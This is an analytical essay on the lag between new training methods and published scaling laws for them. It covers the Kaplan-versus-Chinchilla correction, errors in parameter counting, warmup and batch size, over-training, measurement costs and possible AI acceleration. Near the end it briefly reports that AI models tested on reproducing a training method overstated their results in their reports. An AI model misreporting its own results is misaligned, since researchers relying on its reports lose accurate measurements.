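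Some of the starting points are debatable. Shazeer and colleagues placed their experts between LSTM layers, so one could instead count from GShard, a sparse transformer published in 2020. That would shorten the first lag for sparse models from five years to at most about two. For reasoning models, the form of the law was still unsettled in October 2026, 25 months after o1. Cheng and colleagues got the same mixed result whether they measured compute in GPU-hours or in training steps.

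Developers may also have known these results before anyone published them. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of accuracy against training compute, so the company had measured at least one such curve before outsiders knew of the method. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, several of whom had worked on the first scaling law for sparse models, warned a month after that law was published that its fixed number of training tokens might understate the benefit of adding experts. The correction was published 23 months after that warning.

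Outsiders took even longer to date the change in the capability trend than the first reasoning laws took to appear. Epoch AI put the break in its capability index at 8 April 2024. Its data include a model released on 17 December 2025, so it published this date at least 20 months after the break. Some delay is unavoidable with this method, because a new slope only becomes visible after several more models have come out. Epoch AI also did not look for breaks in the first or last tenth of its dates, so it could not detect one in the most recent months.

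### Two ways to divide the same budget

The first transformer law was right that loss falls smoothly with compute, but it gave poor advice on how to divide that compute. Where Kaplan and colleagues had model size growing as C^0.73, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data both grow roughly as C^0.5. The two rules have very different implications for a developer whose budget grows 100-fold:

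| Rule | Model size | Training data | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 times larger | 3.5 times more | Falls to about an eighth |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times larger | 10 times more | Stays the same |

At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the earlier rule calls for a model with about 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that this model would have a loss of 2.04, compared with Chinchilla's 1.97. A model with a better balance of parameters and training tokens could reach 2.04 with less than a sixth of the compute.

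Developers moved only part of the way towards the earlier rule. Hoffmann and colleagues list the size and training data of the large dense models of the time, from which the same formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute each one wasted:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute used, relative to the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
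| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.9 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 3.0 times |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.0 times |

These models used different data and tokenisers, so the last column is approximate. It suggests developers could have saved between 40% and two thirds of their training compute if they had known the corrected rule. Their models would also have been smaller and cheaper to run.

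### Errors that fell hardest on small models

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the earlier result. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model. A model measured long before its schedule ends has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends when it is measured. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best division of compute.

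Two groups tested this explanation in June 2024, more than four years after the original law, and found that it accounts for little of the difference. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs on models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the earlier result with a similar set-up, then corrected one feature after another. On one of their two collections of web text, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

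| Set-up | Exponent | Growth in model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.84 | 47 times |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.71 | 26 times |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 16 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 14 times |
| Tuned optimiser settings, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 10 times |

The first exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88. They knew their batches were too large for small models, so they estimated what smaller batches would have given and got 0.73. When Porian and colleagues used well-tuned batches but kept the other two errors, they got 0.72.

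The first error was in counting compute. Kaplan and colleagues left out the last layer of the language model, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This omission understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in these experiments and by roughly 90% for the smallest.

The second error concerned warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For many small models that was longer than the best total length of training, so they had to train on more data than was efficient to finish warmup. Because small models appeared to need so much data, the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with compute.

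The third error was using the same batch size, about 520,000 tokens, for all models. With batches that large, a small model trained for the best number of tokens gets only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with a setting that controls how long the optimiser averages past gradients. Their final experiment used no learning-rate decay, yet its exponent matched the Chinchilla rule. When extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, their results also predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

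All three errors changed the exponent because they distorted the results for small models more than those for large ones. If they had raised the compute needed for every model by the same percentage, they would have changed only the prefactor. Errors that vary with model size could distort the LSTM experiments in the same way.

The errors were also hard to notice from the loss. The long warmup and large batches raised the loss of small models, while leaving the last layer out of the count made those models appear to use less compute. These effects nearly cancelled in Porian and colleagues' experiments, so the uncorrected curve of loss against compute almost matched the fully corrected one. A developer could have predicted the loss well from the flawed experiments but would have chosen a bad model size from them.

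Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had counted only parameters outside the embeddings, the tables that represent each token as a list of numbers. These tables make up much of a small model and almost nothing of a large one. Pearce and Song fitted a formula for this relation:

N_total = N + w N^(1/3)

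Here N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and w is about 47,500. The embeddings account for half of all parameters when N is 10 million and about 1% when N is 10 billion. Pearce and Song put this relation into the Chinchilla formula and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had trained. The best model size then no longer follows an exact power law in compute, but a power law fitted over that range has an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted Chinchilla values and 0.74 with the original ones.

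They confirmed this by training five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. They did not identify the warmup problem, and Porian and colleagues think this is why the parameter-counting explanation reproduces the adjusted 0.73 but not the original 0.88. Both studies found that how parameters are counted matters and that learning-rate decay matters little, so the main correction to the first transformer law was right, although the researchers who made it had misidentified the cause.

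### Checking the correction

The fitting error in the Chinchilla study went unreported for 25 months. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the exponent for model size in three ways. Finding the training curve with the lowest loss at each amount of compute gave 0.50, training models of different sizes with the same compute gave 0.49, and fitting the two-term formula to all their results gave 0.46.

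In April 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the reported interval for the third estimate, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the original study probably had fewer than 500. One of its lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. The corrected exponent is 0.51, which agrees with the other two methods. The practical advice still held because it did not depend on the faulty fit.

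Besiroglu and colleagues relied on the published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point to within about 0.01. Nobody could do the same with OpenAI's charts for o1, because their compute axes have no numbers.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the size of each Chinchilla model from its published dimensions and got results that differed from the reported ones by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used. They then tested deliberately distorted counts. Multiplying all the counts by one factor hardly changed the exponent of the size term, but adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, moved it from 0.20 to 0.48. A fixed number is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so this is the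 same kind of distortion as leaving out the embeddings.

Many other scaling laws would be hard to check in this way. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers and counted how many gave the details needed to reproduce them:

| Detail | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with fitted numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definition of the variables | 36 |
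| Description of the evaluation | 29 |
| Description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Li and colleagues found that 15 of the 51 papers they surveyed do not explain how they counted parameters or compute, the detail that misled the field from 2020 to 2022. Most of the papers that report how many data points they fitted a law to used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. The papers also do not agree on how far beyond the data a law remains reliable. Outsiders often lack the means to find an error in a law, so the absence of a published correction is weak evidence that the law is right.

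Researchers are still revising the scaling law for dense transformers, nine years after the transformer appeared. *Skaling* (2026) combines the exponents of the Chinchilla formula with an interaction between model size and data like the one in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. On one large set of training runs, this reduced the error for models larger than those in the fit from 1.48 to 0.47, but the error for the most distant predictions only from 2.46 to 2.32. When the formulas were fitted to a much more limited selection of runs, the error for distant predictions fell far more, from 9.82 to 1.57. A better formula may thus save compute mainly because a small number of runs is enough to fit it.

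### Training past the optimum

Some changes of practice don't require a new scaling law. Developers often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues showed that this over-training leaves the scaling law's exponent unchanged.

The result follows from the two-term formula if its two exponents are equal, which is nearly true of the refitted values. Let M be the number of training tokens per parameter, so that D = MN. With C = 6ND, this gives N = (C/6M)^(1/2) and D = (CM/6)^(1/2). If both exponents are 2h, the formula becomes

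L = E + [A (6M)^h + B (6/M)^h] × C^-h

The ratio M appears only in the prefactor, the expression in square brackets. Models trained with the same ratio therefore lie on a straight line when we plot reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes, and different ratios give parallel lines.

Gadre and colleagues saw such parallel lines in models with 11 to 411 million parameters, trained on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. They then used small runs to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. Training that model took more than 300 times as much compute as all the runs used for the fit.

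By the same formula, with h = 0.18, a model trained at 32 times the best ratio has a reducible loss about 20% higher than the best model for the same compute. To match the best model's loss, the over-trained model needs about 2.8 times the training compute but only 29% as many parameters. Over-training moves the starting point of the curve but does not change its slope, so a forecaster can update an old law with a few runs at the new ratio.

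### What a measurement costs

Fitting a law for a well-understood method now takes little compute. The runs that Gadre and colleagues used for their loss law took about 100 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and those for their benchmark law took about 1,000. Porian and colleagues used 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP for each experiment with a fixed learning-rate schedule. That is about 600 A100-hours at a similar speed, and less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute.

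Finding good settings takes more compute than fitting the curve. Gadre and colleagues searched through 435 small models for good configurations before training the models for their law, and the 100 hours do not include that search. Porian and colleagues used 2.04 × 10^20 FLOP to search for optimiser settings, more than any single experiment with a fixed schedule took. They estimate that models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough for the search, at 7% of the compute. But researchers measuring a new method do not yet know which settings matter, so they have to search widely.

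The learning-rate schedule also affects how much compute is needed. A single run at a constant rate gives a usable loss at many points, but when the rate falls to almost zero at the end, each length of training needs its own run. The extra runs nearly doubled the compute per experiment, to 2.99 × 10^20 FLOP.

Re-measurement takes more compute for sparse models and reinforcement learning. Clark and colleagues had to vary the number of experts, the routing method and the model size, and they trained every model on 130 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the 28 models at their largest size took about 10^21 FLOP each, or about 3 × 10^22 together, which is 5% of Chinchilla's training compute. Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours for their reinforcement learning study. That is 15% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model, and Khatri and colleagues used newer, faster chips.

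### Why the lags differ

Cost alone does not explain the 31-month delay in measuring how transformers scale. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time, or some 440,000 hours, to measure scaling in recurrent and convolutional networks. Khatri and colleagues used slightly fewer hours, but on much faster chips. At least one laboratory could afford a large study when the transformer appeared, but there was less reason to pay for one because few people planned training runs with scaling laws before 2020.

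Late adoption explains much of the long lag for sparse models, which became common at the frontier only in the mid-2020s. A forecaster in 2019 lost little by having no law for a method that hardly anyone used. The lack of a reliable law mattered only once sparse models were being adopted, and Krajewski and colleagues published their corrected law at about that time.

Reasoning models were adopted almost immediately, and by then researchers were used to looking for scaling laws. Some had already measured related methods. Jones published curves for inference-time compute in a board game in 2021, and Hilton and colleagues published scaling laws for reinforcement learning in video games in 2023. Researchers could not get the numbers for language models from either study, but they could learn what to measure.

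Unstable recipes slowed re-measurement, because researchers had to find a recipe that worked at scale before they could measure how it scaled. Pretraining had settled into a standard procedure, while reinforcement learning had many competing ones. Khatri and colleagues describe the practice as "more art than science". They kept their first comparisons to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some of the choices tested became unstable in longer runs. When they fitted curves to several published recipes and then trained for longer, the predictions held well for the stable ones, including their own and one from the Chinese developer MiniMax. If training becomes unstable, a curve fitted to the early part of a run does little to predict the rest.

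Secrecy also delayed outsiders, because OpenAI presented o1 without publishing its training recipe. DeepSeek described its method when it released R1 in January 2025, and Khatri and colleagues could then include that method in their comparison. The lag was only eight or nine months when counted from R1. A developer that publishes its method can shorten the public lag by several months, even if the experiments take as long as before.

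### The lag compared with the pace of progress

A shorter lag in re-measurement helps forecasters less when progress is faster. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete grows about 12-fold in 13 months, the lag for reasoning models. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would grow about 20-fold in 31 months, the first lag for transformers. Measured by growth in capabilities, the lag for reasoning models is therefore not much shorter than the first one for transformers.

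Actual growth during the reasoning lag was somewhat slower than 12-fold. METR's estimates, as listed by Epoch AI, give a time horizon of 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, a sixfold increase before either law was public. Developers also scaled up the new method without waiting for a law. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold from o1 to o3, and Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. All these models came out before September 2025.

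Until a new law appears, a forecaster can only extend an old trend or guess a new one. If the time horizon's doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.6 and the forecaster still uses 7, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 3.4 after 13 months. The first laws for reinforcement learning would not have corrected this error by themselves, because they predict the pass rate on mathematics problems, not the time horizon.

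### Whether AI systems will shorten the lag

AI systems could plausibly speed up the analysis of finished experiments. An agent that proposes a formula can test it on training runs it was not given, and METR found that models do best on tasks whose answers can be checked. Some of the material is already available, because Porian and colleagues published their data, code and models. The Chinchilla fit was checked two years after its chart became public, and an agent could have checked it immediately.

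The causes of the error in the first transformer law would have been harder to find, because someone had to suspect that the warmup was too long and then train new models to test the idea. Each experiment needed only hundreds of GPU-hours, yet the explanation took more than four years, so most of the delay must have come from a lack of attention rather than compute. Cheap research labour from AI systems would help if they are good at deciding what to suspect.

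More labour would save less time on long reinforcement learning runs, because each training step needs the model produced by the previous one. The largest run of Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps. Researchers can run several experiments in parallel, but these would compete for chips that developers also need to train models and serve users.

AI systems may also invent new methods, which would give forecasters more to measure. Direct evidence so far suggests they are much weaker at this. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models tried to match a recent human training method they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their reports also overstated the results, which would be a serious fault in a system used to measure scaling laws. Two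 newer models did better, but they had prior information about the method. The test covered only one method, and AI systems can speed up human inventors without inventing anything themselves.

If AI doubled the speed of both invention and measurement, the re-measurement lag would halve, but so would the time between changes of method. Forecasters would gain only if measurement sped up more than invention. The Epoch AI test gives some reason to expect that in the near term, because fitting a law to existing runs seems easier for current models than inventing a new way to train.

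Publication could remain slow. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A scaling law for a new training method would help competitors in the same way. The private lag could then fall to weeks while outside forecasters wait as long as before, or longer.
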